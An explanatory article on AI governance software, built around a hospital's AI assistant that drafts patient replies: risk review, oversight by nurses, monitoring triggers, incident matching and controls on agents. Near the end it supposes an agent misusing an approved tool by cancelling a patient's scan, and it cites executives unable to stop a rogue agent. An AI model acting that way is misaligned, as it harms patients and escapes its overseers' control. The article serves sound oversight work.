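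### From proposal to a list of risks

The head nurse describes the purpose, the users and the patients affected, and the IT team names the model and vendor. Governance software can use those answers to route the proposal to reviewers. According to The CTO Club's *Trustible Review*, Trustible's product moves low-risk proposals through quickly and sends high-risk ones to full review. The message assistant uses health records and produces text that patients will act on, so it should get full review.

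The software also suggests risks and mitigations, using rules and lists that experts wrote. These lists are probably long, since a vendor looks worse for omitting one risk that materializes than for including ten that never do, so reviewers have to rank the risks. NIST's playbook bases priorities on impact, likelihood, and the resources or methods available. A reply that misses the signs of a heart attack belongs near the top even if it is rare.

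### Matching risks to existing protections

Gamino-Cheong told CHAI that overlooking existing privacy and security measures also slows intake. Once Trustible has helped customers match those measures to risks, they may find that only two or three of "twenty perceived risks" need attention. He gave no data for these numbers. The table shows an illustrative case with eight risks.

| Perceived risk | What the hospital already has | Does it cover the assistant? |
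|---|---|---|
| Outsiders intercept messages | An encrypted website | Yes |
| Someone steals a nurse's login | Two-step login | Yes |
| The assistant stops working | Nurses who can write replies themselves | Yes, while there are enough of them |
| Someone sees a record without good reason | Access controls | Only if the assistant has the same access as the nurse using it |
| The vendor reuses patient data | Standard contract terms | Only if they forbid training on the data |
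| A draft gives a wrong dose or misses an urgent symptom | A nurse who reads every reply | Partly |
| Drafts are worse for patients who write poor English | Nothing | No |
| Patients do not know that AI wrote the draft | A general privacy notice | No |

The hospital has to check two details, about access rights and the vendor's contract, and do new work on the last three risks. The matching saves work, and the next team to propose a tool that handles patient data can reuse most of it.

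But a protection designed for people may not work on software. If the vendor gives the assistant one account that can open every patient's record, the access controls still restrict the nurses but not the assistant. A reviewer who ticked "access controls" without asking about this would take the risk off the list even though the hospital still faced it. The number of risks left is also a poor measure of the danger, because the list still includes a missed heart attack, which matters more than the other seven risks combined.

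The nurse's check needs scrutiny. In *The AI governance conversation is happening in the wrong room*, Butler, a deputy chief information security officer at a health company, argues that a "human in the loop" has become more of a design claim than a control. Butler thinks oversight is meaningful only if it can catch the errors it is meant to catch. In February 2025 Trustible discussed a survey of 319 professionals by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, in which many participants said they had moved from doing tasks to supervising the AI that did them. People often skipped checks, especially on routine work. Trustible recommended user education, interfaces that prompt people to think, and procedures such as compulsory review. It also warned that people who know more about AI may become less willing to use it and may find supervising it more of an effort.

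The hospital could test the nurses' review in a training exercise by planting errors in fifty drafts and counting how many they catch. If they catch forty, about a fifth of such errors would get through. The hospital might then sensibly approve the assistant for only ten nurses and only non-urgent messages, with a line telling patients how the hospital uses AI. The inventory record should include these conditions.

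### Events that should reopen a review

In March 2025 Trustible published a white paper on governance triggers. According to Trustible's newsletter announcing it, the taxonomy covers what each trigger is, how often it is likely to occur, which group is likely to set it off, and whether it is likely to have a big effect on what the AI application does. The newsletter gives two examples, a new model version and a customer's report of a possible incident. Trustible left which action suits each trigger to later publications.

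The table applies the four headings to the message assistant and adds a response. The entries are illustrative, except for Trustible's two sample events, which are adapted.

| Level | Event | How often | Who sets it off | Likely effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | A law on AI in healthcare changes | About once a year | Legislators | Large for some uses, none for others | Find the affected uses in the inventory |
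| Organization | New nurses join | Monthly | Human resources | Small each time, but it adds up | Train them before giving them access |
| Use case | A patient reports a harmful reply | Rarely | The patient | Possibly severe | Pause the assistant and look for similar replies |
| Use case | Another department wants the assistant | A few times a year | Its head | Often large | Reassess the use for the new patients and staff |
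| Model | The vendor adopts a new version | Several times a year | The vendor | Hard to predict | Run the new version on saved messages |

Organizations can judge how much to automate by how often an event happens and its likely effect. Software can assign training to each new nurse, but a report of harm should reach a person who can act on it that day. New model versions come out fairly often and are hard to judge beforehand, so comparing the old and new versions has to be easy enough to do every time.

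How the hospital learns of an event depends on which group set it off. It will hear about a vendor's changes only if the vendor reports them, so the contract should require the vendor to do so, including when it changes the instructions the product gives the model. Trustible's May 2025 newsletter *AI Hallucinations are Increasing* cites research suggesting that models hallucinate significantly more when told to be concise, so a vendor that asked for shorter replies could make the drafts less accurate.

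Some problems develop gradually, without any event. Nurses might edit a little less each month until they are sending most drafts unread. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a US government report based on three workshops and 87 papers, list the right timing for monitoring as an open question, including whether events, the calendar or both should determine it. The hospital would need both. It could review the assistant every six months and set an alert for when nurses send more than, say, 70% of drafts unchanged. The CTO Club describes alerts of this kind in Trustible's product. But software cannot determine whether 70% is the right threshold, and Rao and colleagues found that practitioners often lack both a baseline and reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. The trial with ten nurses would be the time to collect both.

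### Learning from other organizations' failures

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit's public collection of more than 5,000 reports of harm involving AI. In January 2026 its founder named Trustible as the lead company in a one-year trial of corporate sponsorship. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) sets out the terms. Trustible (2026) announced that it would alert customers when new incidents involved a use case, model or vendor in their inventory. Gamino-Cheong added that the company's lists of risks and mitigations "already draw heavily on AIID data".

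By August, Trustible's director of machine learning was explaining why matching incidents by model name works badly. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) point out in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* that a popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses, while the most relevant incident may involve a different model. A hospital that searched for its assistant's model would find stories about fake legal citations and might miss a case in which another company's chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice.

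Trustible matches incidents to inventory entries by comparing intended uses. For each incident, a language model writes a short statement of purpose like one someone might have written before the system went live. It also reduces each inventory entry to a similar statement, leaving out details such as data handling and review status. The software then converts the statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how close they are. An incident in which one coding assistant produced unlicensed code can therefore turn up for a company that uses a different coding assistant. A vague entry would match almost anything or nothing, which is another reason to keep the purpose field specific.

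Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge that the database favors incidents that attracted media or academic attention, so a system with no match may still pose risks. The language model may also misstate a system's purpose. They do not report how many relevant incidents the method misses or how many of its alerts are relevant, which matters because staff who receive twenty useless alerts a week will stop reading them.

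Trustible also uses the same database for its risk lists, which creates a further weakness. A bad reply to one patient's private message rarely makes the news. If the database lacks such cases, the software is less likely to suggest the risk at intake and cannot send an alert about them later. The hospital's own records of complaints and near misses would help fill this gap.

### What the software leaves to people

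Trustible presents its software as a way to keep records, suggest risks and mitigations, route approvals and watch for relevant incidents. The founders leave much of the judgment to people. Kierce told CHAI that each organization has to define what "trust" means for it, and that Trustible "can't be experts in every industry". Kierce also said that the science of measuring some risks, including how much hallucination is acceptable in medicine, is still developing. Clinicians have to set the hospital's limit on wrong doses, which the software can then store.

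Gamino-Cheong came closest to stating a limit of governance software when he told CHAI that people need training and education to recognize hallucinations and their different types. He was talking about the people who use AI and did not mention governance software, but it is fair to infer that a complete inventory record cannot make up for a nurse who doesn't know what a hallucinated drug interaction looks like.

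According to The CTO Club, Trustible's product cannot block a model's deployment or stop a non-compliant output while the system is running. If the assistant drafts a dangerous reply, the governance software will not intercept it, though the nurse or a filter in the vendor's product might.

The review is otherwise a weak source. It earns commissions, praises Trustible's pricing as transparent but later calls it "not publicly transparent", and lists approval workflows and risk assessment as missing after describing both. It also lists few connections to other software, mainly Jira, Microsoft Forms and login services. Trustible, however, tells public agencies that its inventory automatically takes in information about AI systems and tracks their usage, and its OECD entry advertises direct links to the tools machine learning teams use. A buyer should ask for a demonstration with its own systems,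 because staff will have to type in whatever the software cannot collect.

### Does governance software speed up approval?

Trustible tells agencies that its product cuts the time needed to deploy new AI uses "from weeks or days to hours". Kierce told CHAI that organizations with structured governance often dramatically increase the number of uses they deploy. Neither claim came with figures or a named customer. Users can describe their experience with each tool in the OECD catalogue, but Trustible's entry has no examples. The CTO Club reports no measurements of speed either. It describes a setup schedule in which intake and the inventory are running by day 30 and automated risk scoring by day 60, which is slower than Trustible's promise of governance "starting day one" suggests.

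Software could plausibly save some review time. A proposal to summarize staff meetings might sit in someone's inbox for two weeks and then need ten minutes of thought, so software that routed it immediately could get it approved the same day. Software would save less time on the message assistant, because most of its review would be spent on the trial and the training exercise, and a hospital that approved it in hours probably skipped something.

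A higher number of deployed uses would be weak evidence that governance software helps, because organizations buy it when they are expanding their use of AI and the number would probably have risen anyway. Better evidence would be a comparison of approval times before and after the purchase for uses of similar risk, along with a count of approved uses that the organization later had to withdraw or restrict. A customer could work out both from a well-kept inventory, so it is disappointing that Trustible has not published such a comparison.

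### What critics think inventories miss

Lowenstein Sandler's *Project Zero for AI Governance* makes the strongest case against relying on inventories. The law firm says a committee that reviews a quarterly inventory report "is governing a document". It argues that after something goes wrong, regulators and courts will want to know how a particular outcome came about and who had the authority to allow it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft replies to patients, and a patient with chest pain receives a reply advising rest. The inventory would show that the hospital approved the assistant in March, on condition that a nurse read every reply, but not what the assistant took from the patient's record, what it drafted or what the nurse changed.

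The firm wants organizations to begin by mapping where AI makes or influences decisions. In its example, one tool drafts replies to customers, another decides which customers have priority, and a third issues refunds. Each tool might have its own entry and owner, with nobody responsible for who gets a refund. The organization should then keep evidence of where each decision began, how the AI became involved, what it did and who was accountable. The firm found no single product that could trace a decision from input to action.

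The firm is right about the evidence, and the hospital should save each draft alongside the reply the nurse sent. The saved drafts also need protection because they contain health information. The argument is less convincing as a reason to do without an inventory. The firm advises starting with three to five decisions that affect customers or employees in regulated or sensitive areas, and an organization can choose those more sensibly from a list of its uses. The map will also go out of date, and the firm itself expects teams to revisit it repeatedly. An inventory of use cases is already closer to such a map than a list of software is. It could handle the refund example with one record for the decision, linked to all three tools. The article draws on the firm's observations at a 2026 security conference and does not compare organizations that used the two methods.

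A second criticism is that registries help companies see problems but give nobody the authority to act on them. The head of AI and data governance at Adobe makes this argument in *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. According to the article, leaders at every Fortune 500 company will claim to govern their AI, but most people cannot say who would shut down a harmful model. The article offers no data for this. The 5-Minute AI Decision, a business newsletter, reports that 35% of executives admit they could not immediately stop a rogue AI agent, but the figure is secondhand and covers only agents.

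The "owner" of the message assistant might be the head nurse, who proposed it and might be reluctant to switch it off because the nursing staff would then have to write every reply by hand. Adobe named an owner for every system and also set up a central committee that can escalate problems and reports to the trust and security organization instead of the product team. The hospital could add a field for the person who can switch the assistant off, choose someone outside the nursing department, and hold a drill to make sure that person knows how.

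Gamino-Cheong agrees with much of this. Calling for governance across a system's full lifecycle, with monitoring and feedback after approval, means accepting that an intake record is not enough. The critics' most useful additions concern who should be able to stop a system and what evidence an organization would need to explain a single decision, neither of which Gamino-Cheong discussed in the CHAI interview.

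### Agents that change after approval

Suppose the hospital later lets the assistant book appointments without a nurse approving each step. The assistant is now an agent. If someone then connects it to the system for ordering repeat prescriptions, the use has changed a great deal, even though the model, vendor and name in the inventory are the same.

Several companies that work on AI governance described this problem in 2026. A product manager at OneTrust warned that the gap between the use an organization approves and what its staff build is widening, according to Enterprise AI World's *Ensuring Trust in AI Agents with OneTrust and Strategy*. On a McKinsey podcast, Rich Isenberg called agency "a transfer of decision rights" and said that governance must still define each agent's scope, inventory and ownership in a form that people can audit. Both firms sell help with the problem. Rao and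 colleagues, who do not, also cite research for the point that agents and their operating environments can change.

Trustible suggested in May 2025 that organizations might govern agents somewhat as they manage employees, with defined roles, performance reviews, updates and, if necessary, termination. The comparison helps in deciding what to record. But an employer relies on a payment limit that the bank enforces, not an annual review, to stop a clerk from transferring a million dollars. Microsoft makes a similar comparison with expense approvals, where people make mistakes all the time and companies manage the risk with audits, other controls and limits on the damage.

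ModelOp, a competitor of Trustible, sells a control of this kind. Its chief technology officer, Jim Olsen, describes a gateway between agents and their tools in Tech Barometer's *ModelOps CTO On Strong Governance Is Essential for Agentic AI*. The gateway monitors which tools each use case calls and blocks any that the use case is not approved to use. A gateway like this could keep the inventory up to date as tools are added. The assistant could not use the prescription system until someone had added the system to the assistant's record, and the request to add it would trigger a review.

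The gateway would not catch misuse of an approved tool. An agent with permission to manage appointments might cancel one patient's scan to make room for another's, and nobody can list every such action in advance. Checking every action afterwards is also impractical. If the agent took 2,000 actions a day and each check took a minute, checking a day's actions would take more than 33 hours. Checking a random 100 would take under two hours, but if two of the 2,000 actions were harmful, the sample would include at least one of them only about one day in ten. The hospital would do better to let the agent book appointments on its own, require a person to confirm every cancellation, and focus its checks on the patients a delay could harm most.
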